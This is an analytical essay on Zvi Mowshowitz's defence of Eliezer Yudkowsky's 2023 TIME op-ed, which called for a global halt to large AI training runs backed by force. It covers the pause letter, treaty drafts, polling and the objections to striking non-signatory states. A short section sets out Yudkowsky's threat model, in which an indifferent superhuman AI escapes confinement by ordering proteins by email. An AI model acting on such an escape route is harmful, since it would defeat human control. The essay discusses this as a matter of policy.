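# Zvi Mowshowitz on the backlash to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME op-ed

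## The pause letter and the op-ed that answered it

On 29 March 2023 TIME published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence for about twenty years. Yudkowsky argued that if anyone used present methods to build an AI much smarter than people, it would kill everyone on Earth. He wanted governments to halt the largest AI training runs everywhere and indefinitely, and to be prepared to bomb a datacenter that broke the halt. He was replying to the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for a halt of at least six months. Much of the public reaction focused on the bombing proposal, and in April 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a long analysis of that reaction.

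In 2000, Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky realised that giving such a system human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem, now called alignment. By 2020, MIRI's leaders had grown pessimistic about solving it in time, and in 2023 they shifted much of their effort to public communication. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, says he had been writing about AI for less than two months when the letter came out.

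### Why training runs and chips

Yudkowsky and the letter's signatories both targeted the training run, the computation a company uses to produce a frontier model. A training run occupies thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make this hardware practical to govern. A cluster of that size draws enough electricity for outsiders to detect it. Because chips are physical objects, a state can withhold them much more easily than data or algorithms. Computation is easy to measure and report. A few firms dominate several steps of chip production.

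A finished model is far harder to control than its training. According to *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a single cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. Anyone who has them can copy them, and a state that deleted its copies might never convince a rival that it had deleted them all. A limit on training therefore works only if it takes effect before the dangerous model exists.

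The method has a weakness that bears on Yudkowsky's proposed ceiling on training. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year on the estimates Barnett collects. A model that needs a huge cluster today would need a ninth of that computation in two years at the slow end of the range, and 1/3,600 of it at the fast end. A fixed ceiling therefore becomes less effective over time, and someone has to keep lowering it. Barnett thinks the approach would probably become unworkable at some point if algorithms went on improving unchecked, for instance once a single consumer GPU was enough.

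### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used its letter to call on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research would continue.

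During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough that any system that met them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The list for policymakers was longer and included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. The letter's reasons ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

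According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. The institute named both men among the signatories, along with Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. By 31 March more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, and the count on the letter's page is now 31,810. The early list was unreliable because someone had shared the embargoed letter on social media, and people had maliciously added others' names before the institute was ready to check them.

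Nobody at the institute seems to have thought six months would be enough to make AI safe. Its FAQ concedes that the governance work "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The institute hoped that competing companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed, and that a joint commitment would relieve each of the fear of losing ground. Its precedent was the 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, after which biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and settled rules for resuming the work. The FAQ suggests defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by a threshold on the total computation in a training run, because most researchers regard that as a good proxy for a system's power.

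### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thought the letter placed the danger at the wrong stage. It referred to "human-competitive" intelligence, but he worried about the next stage, when AI becomes smarter than people. In the TIME op-ed, he wrote that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a lab might cross one without noticing.

Yudkowsky expected that a superhuman AI built with anything like current techniques would not care about humans or sentient life in general. He thought engineers could in principle make an AI care, but that nobody yet knows how, because nobody understands the "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" inside these systems. He argued that an indifferent AI would be dangerous even without malice, because it could use the atoms people are made of for something else.

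He also expected humanity to lose any conflict with such a system, and compared the contest to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. Confining the AI to computers would not help for long. Laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email them, and a sufficiently intelligent system could use that service to build its own physical tools.

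The field of AI took more than sixty years to reach its present capabilities, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first serious failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody to learn from it. He thought no lab had an adequate plan. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment research, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all. He wrote that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would go on without them.

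The gap between six months and thirty years helps explain why he refused to sign. He called the moratorium "an improvement on the margin" and expressed respect for everyone who had signed, but objected that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". His second reason was honesty. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the risk of extinction, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build the technology. He thought people who reasoned so sensibly deserved to hear how bad the situation was, and that promising a fix in six months would mislead them.

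In an article this short, Yudkowsky asserts much of his case. His proposal depends on the claims that indifference is the default and that humanity would surely lose, and he supports them mostly with analogies. He wrote that many researchers "steeped in these issues" shared his expectation, which may be true, but opinion in the wider field is more varied. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIRI itself, cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Asked about AI that outperforms humans at every task, 38% put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. That shows widespread concern, but it is far from Yudkowsky's view that extinction is "the obvious thing that would happen". Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt.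 If they are right, one can support the moratorium while being much less confident than Yudkowsky that extinction would follow.

### The proposal and the enforcement passage

The TIME op-ed sets out what Yudkowsky thought governments would have to do:

- Impose a moratorium on new large training runs that is worldwide and has no end date. Governments and militaries get no exemption. He considered one for AIs trained only on problems in biology, without text from the internet, and said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.
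- Shut down all the large GPU clusters.
- Put a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years as training algorithms improve.
- Track every GPU sold, and make immediate multinational agreements so that the prohibited work does not move abroad.
- Enforce all this, if necessary by military force and against countries that never joined.

Yudkowsky gave no figures, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the most developed form of the idea, does. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be over the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored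 facility. The treaty is gentler than the op-ed in letting existing models keep running, but stricter in restricting research into better algorithms, which Yudkowsky's list doesn't mention. That omission looks like a real gap in the 2023 version, because algorithms improve so fast that a ceiling on computing power would have to fall very quickly to work alone.

The enforcement passage consists of two sentences in consecutive paragraphs, and most of the later dispute concerns their exact wording. In the first, Yudkowsky wrote that if "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the second, he wrote that nuclear powers should make it explicit in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is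 "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

On a plain reading, only states would use force, and only after someone had started to build what the agreement forbids. But the target could be in a country that never agreed to the ban, even so. The passage about running some risk of nuclear exchange does not specify who would fire the first nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky wrote two days later that he had meant retaliation by the country whose datacenter the allies had struck. The starkest phrase in the piece puts preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and the surrounding text does not soften it.

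### Two texts in the same week

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, but some people who agreed with him did. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, signed it as a step in the right direction while endorsing the op-ed as the better statement of his views. Mowshowitz reports this in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, a post he wrote within days. He deliberately kept the post separate from the op-ed, which he promised to discuss later.

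Mowshowitz welcomed the letter, though he expected the pause itself to achieve almost nothing. By his count, at most four organisations could train a system beyond GPT-4 within six months, and during a pause they could still gather data, refine their techniques and build products on their existing models. GPT-5 might then arrive a little later and be a little better. He also saw little chance that a system of that generation would threaten human survival. He valued the pause as practice, because companies that had once stopped together would have some reason to trust one another when stopping mattered. He thought a lack of such trust was often the biggest barrier to coordination, and that waiting until the danger was plain would mean starting too late. He agreed that training was the right place to intervene, and described every later step as "a relative cakewalk" for a rogue group.

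His main complaint was that the letter mixed social harms, such as propaganda and lost jobs, with the risk that AI takes control of the future or kills everyone, although the two call for different responses. He assumed the mixing was deliberate, since a pause in training could lay the groundwork for dealing with either. He doubted that this approach had won many allies. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, both concerned with present harms, had attacked the letter anyway.

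The mixing also affected the standard of proof. The signatories wanted powerful systems developed only once there was confidence that their effects would be positive, which Mowshowitz thought was close to asking for a ban without saying so. He would have left out jobs and asked for certainty that a system could be contained and posed no existential risk. He thought anyone who wanted a ban should say so openly, and he credited Yudkowsky with doing that, calling a permanent rule this early "a not-insane position". But he listed the fear that government enforcement would be a dystopian nightmare among the reasonable objections, and admitted that he did not know how to avoid that. He didn't think this objection counted against a voluntary six-month pause, though it plainly does count against the op-ed's programme.

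In October 2025, Mowshowitz wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that his initial happiness about the pause letter had been a mistake, and noted that he had declined to sign it.

The op-ed came up at a White House press briefing the day after it appeared. According to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter first asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wished. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies him as its correspondent Peter Doocy. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and to a "comprehensive process" already under way. Doocy then quoted a MIRI expert who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this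 did not sound good. People laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. He continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She repeated that a process was in place and said that the White House had seen the letter and understood its signatories' concerns.

Doocy did not mention airstrikes or nuclear weapons, so the administration never had to respond to the enforcement passage. When asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, Jean-Pierre said the administration was taking AI "very seriously". She closed the exchange by thanking Doocy for the drama. The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", the detention of an American journalist in Russia.

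## Mowshowitz's defence of the op-ed and his reservations

Mowshowitz published his analysis about a week after the op-ed. The next day, in his weekly roundup *AI 6 Agents of Change* (2023), he flagged the post as important and explained that he hadn't had time to respond properly earlier. He spent the first half of the post arguing that most of the loud criticism misread Yudkowsky's proposal, and the rest explaining where he disagreed with Yudkowsky. He was less sure of doom, didn't regard a worldwide halt as the only hope, and would have left out the two sentences that caused most of the backlash.

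### How people reacted

Mowshowitz wrote that the op-ed led many readers to take the risk of extinction more seriously, but that most of the loudest people said Yudkowsky had called for violence. He thought they had confused a willingness to bomb a datacenter as a last resort, to enforce an international agreement, with a demand to bomb one now. He said many also equated accepting some risk of a nuclear exchange with wanting to nuke people, and treated anyone who did not equate the two as dishonest.

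Some critics tried to tie Yudkowsky, and anyone who associated with him, to terrorism, murder or a doomsday cult. Mowshowitz took them to imply that because one man had said something awful, nobody could argue about the dangers of superintelligent AI any more, and he objected to this. Many others repeated old dismissals of the risk as if they settled the matter. He singled out the claim that AI systems have not been dangerous so far, so future ones won't be either. He answered that nobody involved had predicted that systems like current ones would be dangerous in that way.

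Mowshowitz didn't count these reactions, and he seems to have drawn them mostly from Twitter. They are decent evidence of what prominent critics said, but weak evidence of how TIME's ordinary readers took the piece.

According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen thought that Yudkowsky's attempt to speak so directly was a sign that he was not so intelligent, and that people should rethink what intelligence is and what it is good for. Mowshowitz agreed that the rethinking was worth doing, but added that if high intelligence implies hiding one's true beliefs, Cowen should consider what highly intelligent AIs might do. This is a neat reply, but it doesn't address whether the op-ed was tactically foolish, which may have been most of what Cowen meant.

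Mowshowitz particularly praised the response from Roon, a pseudonymous Twitter commentator on AI. Roon wrote "Genuinely appreciate the intellectual honesty", and looked down on people who think doom is extremely likely but won't say outright what they think should be done about it.

### Law and force

Mowshowitz's main argument concerns what people mean by a "call for violence". Governments ultimately enforce their laws with armed police, and they enforce treaties in much the same way, so anyone who proposes a law is proposing force against people who break it. Almost everyone except a strict pacifist accepts this, and hardly anyone would describe a tax bill as a call for violence. In ordinary use, Mowshowitz wrote, the phrase means a call for unlawful acts that no state has sanctioned, or for launching a war or some other specific and imminent violent act. Yudkowsky had asked governments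 to agree on a rule and be willing to enforce it. Mowshowitz compared this to being willing to shoot bank robbers so that people don't try to rob banks.

He also had a practical reason for defending the distinction. He urged readers not to commit violence over AI risk or encourage any private citizen to do so. If "violence" covers both a treaty and a murder, anyone who condemns violence but supports having a police force contradicts himself, and the condemnation becomes meaningless. Mowshowitz credited Alyssa Vance, Richard Ngo and Joe Zimmerman with reminding people of this. Stefan Schubert made the same point in a parody where someone condemns terrorism against AI labs and is told that he must then oppose any ambitious regulation of AI.

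Yudkowsky had distinguished individual violence from state force before he wrote the op-ed. On 10 February 2023, he complained of a campaign to falsely claim that alignment theorists advocate violence. He then had to clarify that by violence he meant individuals initiating force. He still wanted police officers to exist, and he favoured in principle using military force to shut down laboratories working on superpathogens.

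Yudkowsky gave a fuller defence on 30 March, in an addendum to reposted copies of the TIME op-ed. He wrote that George Orwell considered it a totalitarian tactic to describe mass graves in vague euphemisms, because a government could then win support for a brutal policy without having to justify the harm. Robert Heinlein, he wrote, thought it beneath a citizen's dignity to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who defend his peace. Yudkowsky took from both that a writer who proposes a treaty should admit that enforcing it may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. In his view, critics who quoted his frankness as a call for violence were punishing him for following that rule. He invited them to argue instead that the treaty was not worth the force it might require.

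In the addendum, Yudkowsky allowed that some lawful force is bad and that one can make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery. To illustrate the difference between lawful and unlawful force, he gave the example of a city councillor who enforces zoning rules that Yudkowsky thinks are wrong. He said that shooting the councillor would harm society, and that the killer would be misusing language if he said the councillor had been violent first.

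None of this explains why lawfulness should matter so much to the people subjected to force. Yudkowsky gave a reason in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which he wrote after someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a Molotov cocktail. He argued that in a state that works well, force comes from a few known sources, and people can avoid it by learning and obeying those sources' rules. He wanted the force behind a ban on superintelligence to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". This account seems better than the one he gave in 2023, because even people living under an unjust law have reason to value being able to predict and avoid force.

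Some readers rejected the distinction. In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's op-ed, a German commenter wrote that a person shot by the police is no less dead because the shooting was legal, and that confusing the legal with the moral has led to horrors. The commenter was still "highly sympathetic" to Yudkowsky for not mincing words, since anyone who wants such a treaty to work is supporting violent enforcement if diplomacy fails. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had taken care to acknowledge the violence. A commenter on the 2026 essay raised the more awkward objection that state force is not always predictable, since the Crown was the side violating the norms when Parliament fought Charles I.

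Despite these objections, Mowshowitz's claim about ordinary usage looks right for enforcement among countries that have accepted the rule. It fits less easily when the target is a country that never joined. The claim also doesn't establish that the force would be worth using, as Mowshowitz acknowledged when he called the wisdom of any particular strike a tactical question. The argument over the label continued into 2026, when Liron Shapira conceded in a debate with John Alioto that the proposal involves violence as a last resort, but replied that any proposal for a strictly enforced treaty does too.

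### The double bind

Mowshowitz complained that critics had for years made two opposite accusations against people who worry about extinction. One was that they would be calling for violence or assassinations if they really believed everyone would die. The other was that their words would get someone killed. He found both in what Mike Solana, founder of the publication Pirate Wires, wrote about the op-ed, first in short posts and then at length.

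Solana, in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, compared believers in AI doom to opponents of abortion. He wrote that he had never believed people who called abortion murder, except those who planted pipe bombs at clinics, because anyone who knew of a factory killing babies down the road would surely act. He did not suspect Yudkowsky of planning to attack any engineers, because Yudkowsky's "revealed preferences" were for podcasts. But he wrote that the world has plenty of unstable people looking for a reason to do something terrible, and he ended the piece with the warning "You're going to get someone killed."

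Mowshowitz sarcastically treated the two accusations as contradictory, but they aren't quite. A speaker can be insincere while some of his listeners believe him, which appears to be what Solana had in mind. The accusations are better judged separately.

The accusation of insincerity is weak because it assumes that violence would help. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky argued in detail that it would not. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the lab, Google would replace him. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die a little later. He compared the critics' reasoning to asking how sure a parent must be that a child has cancer before killing puppies, which doesn't cure cancer. So a person can expect extinction and still see no use in attacking an engineer. Some readers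 disliked how much the essay relied on violence being ineffective, since this seemed to imply that terrorism would be fine if it worked. According to one of them, Yudkowsky denied having said so and pointed to an older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

The warning about unstable listeners is harder to answer, because it holds even if Yudkowsky was sincere and even if an attacker was wrong to think his attack would help. Mowshowitz was right that the warning has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it matters for how to talk about the danger. The attack on Altman's home makes the warning hard to dismiss, whatever part the op-ed played in that attack.

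Solana also complained that the AI apocalypse was speculative and that the only non-speculative violence was what Yudkowsky had suggested. He recalled that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Work continued, and "Now we have nuclear power." He admitted that this was a single anecdote. He said he would reconsider if someone showed him real evidence of an impending catastrophe, and on that point he disagrees more with Yudkowsky's forecast than with his ethics.

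### Nuclear weapons and red lines

Mowshowitz wrote that Yudkowsky "absolutely did not, at any time," call for using nuclear weapons, and that anyone who said otherwise had misread the piece, was exaggerating or lying, or had heard a garbled version. He took being willing to risk a nuclear exchange to mean that you don't simply give up when someone announces that he is building a machine you expect to kill everyone and that he also has nuclear weapons.

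Yudkowsky's addendum of 31 March supports this reading, since the nuclear strike he had in mind was the other side's retaliation. He wrote that the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him, and he gave a reason for countries to announce in advance that they would bomb a datacenter despite the risk of retaliation. In his example, the United States, Britain and China come to believe that a large training run could kill their populations, and Russia starts to build the necessary cluster. The three allies would bomb it even if they were certain that Russia would retaliate, because they would think the alternative worse. The most dangerous situation is one in which Russia expects them to back down and keeps building, because the allies then bomb the site and start a war that neither side would have chosen with accurate information. If the allies announce their intentions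 well in advance, Russia has a reason not to build. Yudkowsky noted that this holds even if the allies are wrong about the danger, since what Russia should expect depends only on what they believe and intend.

Mowshowitz agreed that a country willing to bomb a Russian datacenter in dire circumstances is much safer if it says exactly what would trigger the bombing. The logic seems sound, but it only works if the other side believes the announcement. Yudkowsky blamed both world wars on a lack of clarity about what would make countries fight, and in 2026 he added that Hitler had misread soft diplomatic language as conciliatory. A commenter corrected him, saying that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself and Hitler that the British were bluffing. If so, plainer language might not have helped much.

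Mowshowitz's "at any time" also went too far, although his denial is accurate for the op-ed. Commenters on the 2026 essay quoted a spoken remark, made before the op-ed, in which Yudkowsky wondered how the world might reach a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. He gave North Korea as an example of a country that might defy a ban. In a reply that one commenter reproduced, Yudkowsky said that he had forgotten the remark, and that he had been speaking off the cuff and picturing a world that had survived, not endorsing a policy for getting there. He recanted the phrasing and apologised for it. The remark makes the critics' misreading of the op-ed a little more forgivable, at least for any who had heard it.

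### How far Mowshowitz agreed

Mowshowitz shared most of Yudkowsky's concerns and thought most of his individual arguments about the physical world were correct. He put a "substantial probability" on human extinction, without giving a number, but did not share Yudkowsky's confidence. Much of his hope was that sufficiently capable systems would be harder to create than people think, and that nobody would build them soon. If someone did, he had a hard time imagining a good outcome for humanity. So they seem to have disagreed more about how close superintelligence was than about what it would do.

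Mowshowitz wrote that, for someone who believes what Yudkowsky believes, Yudkowsky's proposal is "the only known sane proposal there is to be made". Given his own beliefs, Mowshowitz strongly endorsed work to slow or stop very large training runs, with global limits on their size and international enforcement. But there were limits to what he would sacrifice for this, and he thought other paths also gave humanity a substantial chance of survival, so it was not obvious to him that he should concentrate his efforts there. He added that many people shouldn't support the proposal as it stood, because they didn't expect such AI soon or didn't see how a halt would help.

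Mowshowitz was also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about an agreement. Yudkowsky wrote in his addendum that he did not expect governments to adopt the policy. Mowshowitz thought they could pause training and enforce the pause, probably without bombing anything, and that a deal would be very much in China's interest. A commenter who wrote as a Chinese insider replied that China's intellectuals did not take the risk seriously and that, after American restrictions on chip exports, Beijing would see any treaty as an attempt to hold it back. Yudkowsky answered that nobody in the United States had cared three years earlier either.

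Mowshowitz also now believed that enforcement did not have to become a "dystopian nightmare". When he wrote about the pause letter days earlier, he had not known how to avoid that outcome. He did not explain what had changed, and this is probably the least supported part of his case.

### The 46% poll

Mowshowitz cited a recent poll as evidence that ordinary people might accept restrictions. In the poll, 46% of Americans, and 60% of those under 30, were somewhat or very concerned that AI could end human life on Earth. He thought common sense suggested scaling back an activity if people are even somewhat concerned that it will end human life.

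The figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a survey of 20,810 US adults on 3 April. YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The question came third, after one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and one about a pause in AI development that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Both earlier questions could have primed people to worry.

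YouGov tested whether question order had affected the result by surveying 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. The new survey left out the question about AI overtaking people and moved the question about a pause to the end. It also let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. The result hardly changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so question order doesn't explain the 46%.

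A commenter in the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that "concerned" is ambiguous, since people may answer according to how likely they think the outcome is or how terrible it would be. The second survey gives some reason to suspect the latter, since 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general when YouGov asked before naming any cause, which suggests that naming a cause raises the figure.

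The poll therefore shows that worry about AI was widespread in April 2023, but it shows much less about what people would give up because of that worry. In the second survey, between 57% and 61% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording. That fits Mowshowitz's appeal to common sense, but nobody asked respondents about an indefinite halt or airstrikes. By YouGov (2024), the share at least somewhat concerned about extinction by AI had slipped to 39%.

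### What he would not have written or answered

Mowshowitz would have written the op-ed differently even if he had fully shared Yudkowsky's model of the risk. He would have asked for the same international ban on large training runs but tried to avoid "the two key often quoted sentences", to give hostile readers less ammunition. He accepted that the result would have been less stark and explicit. He did not call Yudkowsky's choice a mistake, because boldness can work, and a reporter had raised the op-ed at the White House. He thought it hard to know, especially in advance, which bold statements win attention and which only invite a backlash.

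In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky explains that if he hadn't mentioned enforcement, people would have said he didn't realise somebody might have to enforce his pretty treaty. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post made much the same point in 2023, asking whether the debate would then have stuck on why anyone should pass an unenforceable law. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that he should have left enforcement out, but a weaker defence of his particular wording. He could have said that states would use force to uphold the ban without ranking AI extinction above a full nuclear exchange.

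Mowshowitz was more critical of what Yudkowsky said afterwards. People on Twitter asked Yudkowsky extreme hypothetical questions, and he felt obliged to answer them all. He joked that he would immediately lose all his "magic powers" if he ever failed to answer an absurd hypothetical honestly. Mowshowitz compared Yudkowsky's position to that of a company whose users try every trick to make its chatbot produce something appalling, a test that no human would pass either. He admired Yudkowsky's openness and wished more people had it. But he thought people asked some of the questions mainly to create an "attack surface", and that answering them was neither wise nor good for the planet.

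He judged at least two of the answers "importantly incorrect and importantly unwise to say". He considered others correct but unwise to give on the internet, or unwise in their details. In Yudkowsky's place, he would often have silently declined to answer, even when his true answer was the same as Yudkowsky's. He did not quote the worst examples, to avoid spreading them, and left readers to find them through his links. That was considerate, but it means he made the most serious criticism in the post without saying which two answers he thought wrong, or why.

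## The strongest objections to the enforcement passage

Mowshowitz compared enforcing the halt to shooting bank robbers. But a bank robber is subject to the law he breaks, whereas Yudkowsky was willing to bomb "a country outside the agreement", which the agreement would not bind. Some careful critics objected to that wording. Others argued that a policy of strikes would not even prevent extinction, and some people who shared Yudkowsky's concerns thought he had expressed himself badly.

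### Countries that never joined

On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one defender of the op-ed described the proposal as an international treaty "with teeth". A critic replied that it went considerably further, because Yudkowsky wanted to attack any country that built a sufficiently powerful AI, whether or not it had signed. Another reader took "rogue datacenter" to mean one run by a reckless private group or a terrorist cell. That reading doesn't weaken the objection much because, as someone pointed out in reply, such a group would almost certainly operate inside some country's borders, and bombing it would be a serious incursion into that country.

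Mowshowitz's argument about lawful force only partly survives this objection. Yudkowsky was still addressing governments, not private citizens. But Mowshowitz's own definition of a call for violence included a call for "launching a war", and bombing a country that has broken no promise comes close to that. The UN Security Council could in principle authorise force against a country that had signed nothing, but not against Russia, China or the United States, because each has a veto.

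Mowshowitz did have a justification that doesn't depend on consent. He thought it "quite reasonable" for a consensus of powerful nations to set rules that protect the human race and to enforce them, even under threat of retaliation. This claim about when force is justified may be right, but calling the force lawful doesn't establish it.

Yudkowsky conceded part of the objection in his 31 March addendum to the TIME op-ed. He agreed that most international agreements, including the one on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only their signatories, and that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare it would strike a non-signatory. But he thought a plan that needed every country to join voluntarily would be impossible. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Without it, he wrote, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when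 it invaded Kuwait.

Osirak is a reasonable precedent for the claim that a state can destroy a dangerous facility abroad without starting a major war, but a poor one for lawful force. One commenter who thought Israel had been right to attack noted that no treaty had sanctioned the raid and that it was illegal under international law. The Security Council condemned it unanimously. Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bombed a country that had. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike Russia in Yudkowsky's example.

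The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty helps explain why he wanted to include outsiders anyway. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing and that North Korea did so after signing. Humanity has survived all four failures, but would not survive even one involving superintelligence if Yudkowsky is right. The draft would deny AI chips to countries that stay out and commit members to a process for settling disputes, to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions".

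The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require members only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on non-members, not to enforce it themselves. Yet Scher and colleagues also write that the coalition must act as needed to ensure that non-signatories cooperate. So MIRI has softened the wording since 2023, but it still wants to constrain countries that never agreed to the ban.

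Some readers would not accept the distinction between lawful force and violence even for members. The German commenter who warned against confusing the legal with the moral wrote that if force by a state is not violence, then the American bombing of Vietnam was non-violent. The commenter also mentioned Breonna Taylor, whom American police shot in her home without her knowing who was shooting or why. These examples bear on Yudkowsky's later argument that people can predict and avoid lawful force. A government outside the agreement could avoid a strike by not building the datacenter, but people who lived nearby might have no say in that decision.

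Other readers objected to the choice of Russia as the example. Under Mowshowitz's post, one non-American reader asked whether his supporters would bomb an American datacenter if China and Russia accepted the ban and the United States refused. The reader found the Russian example unpleasant and suspected a Western bias. A Russian who planned to translate the text decided to change "Russian" to "[other country's]" and wrote, "Will feel safer that way."

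Several people, including one American, answered that they would support bombing the American site. Another compared the case to an American programme to build a bioweapon with a 100% fatality rate, which other countries would be within their rights to attack once diplomacy had failed. These answers address the charge of hypocrisy but not the inequality of power. The op-ed had already ruled out any exception for the United States or its military, but few coalitions could bomb an American datacenter and survive the response, so even a rule that applied equally would mostly threaten weaker countries.

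### Whether strikes would work

The day after the op-ed appeared, the pseudonymous EA Forum writer titotal argued in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* (2023) that threatening to bomb datacenters in nuclear-armed countries would make everyone less safe. titotal first imagined the roles reversed, with Xi Jinping deciding that AI is an imminent threat to humanity and threatening to bomb datacenters in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. titotal put the chance of American compliance below 1%, because Americans would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would invite further ultimatums from China and others. They would probably speed up their AI research to defend themselves, and hide the datacenters. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war.

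titotal recognised that Yudkowsky had proposed a treaty among many countries and not a sudden threat from one. But if a nuclear-armed country refused to sign and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would be in China's position.

In the comments, RobertM replied that this was not blackmail. A successful blackmailer can come back for more, whereas the coalition would want one fixed thing, a world without datacenters capable of the largest training runs. Daniel_Eth imagined a ladder of escalation in which governments would ask nicely, then try diplomacy, then sanctions, then military threats, and would bomb only if all of that failed. A 2025 deterrence proposal includes a comparable ladder.

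titotal answered by comparing two treaties that differ only in whether they include a clause about bombing datacenters in nuclear-armed countries. The clause matters only if such a country starts to build, and at that point it demands the very ultimatum that titotal expects to fail. This is a useful way to isolate the disputed policy, but it leaves out deterrence. A credible clause could also make it less likely that the country starts to build at all. titotal allowed that the clause might work after a disaster, for instance if an AI from a cluster of the size used for GPT-4 had already killed millions of people, because both sides would then see such clusters as weapons. That seems right to me as a condition on the policy's success, and it was plainly not met in March 2023.

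titotal's next argument was that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options. It could spend billions or even trillions on alignment research and recruit the best people from every field. It could also impose sanctions on a defiant country, or try to cut off its internet access and its supply of chips. Larks replied that the world takes murder seriously too, and that part of taking it seriously is being prepared to use force against murderers. David Mathers objected that this would justify state violence in response to any threat at all. Another commenter, dsj, added that most treaties rely on sanctions or on the threat that other parties will stop complying, and not on war.

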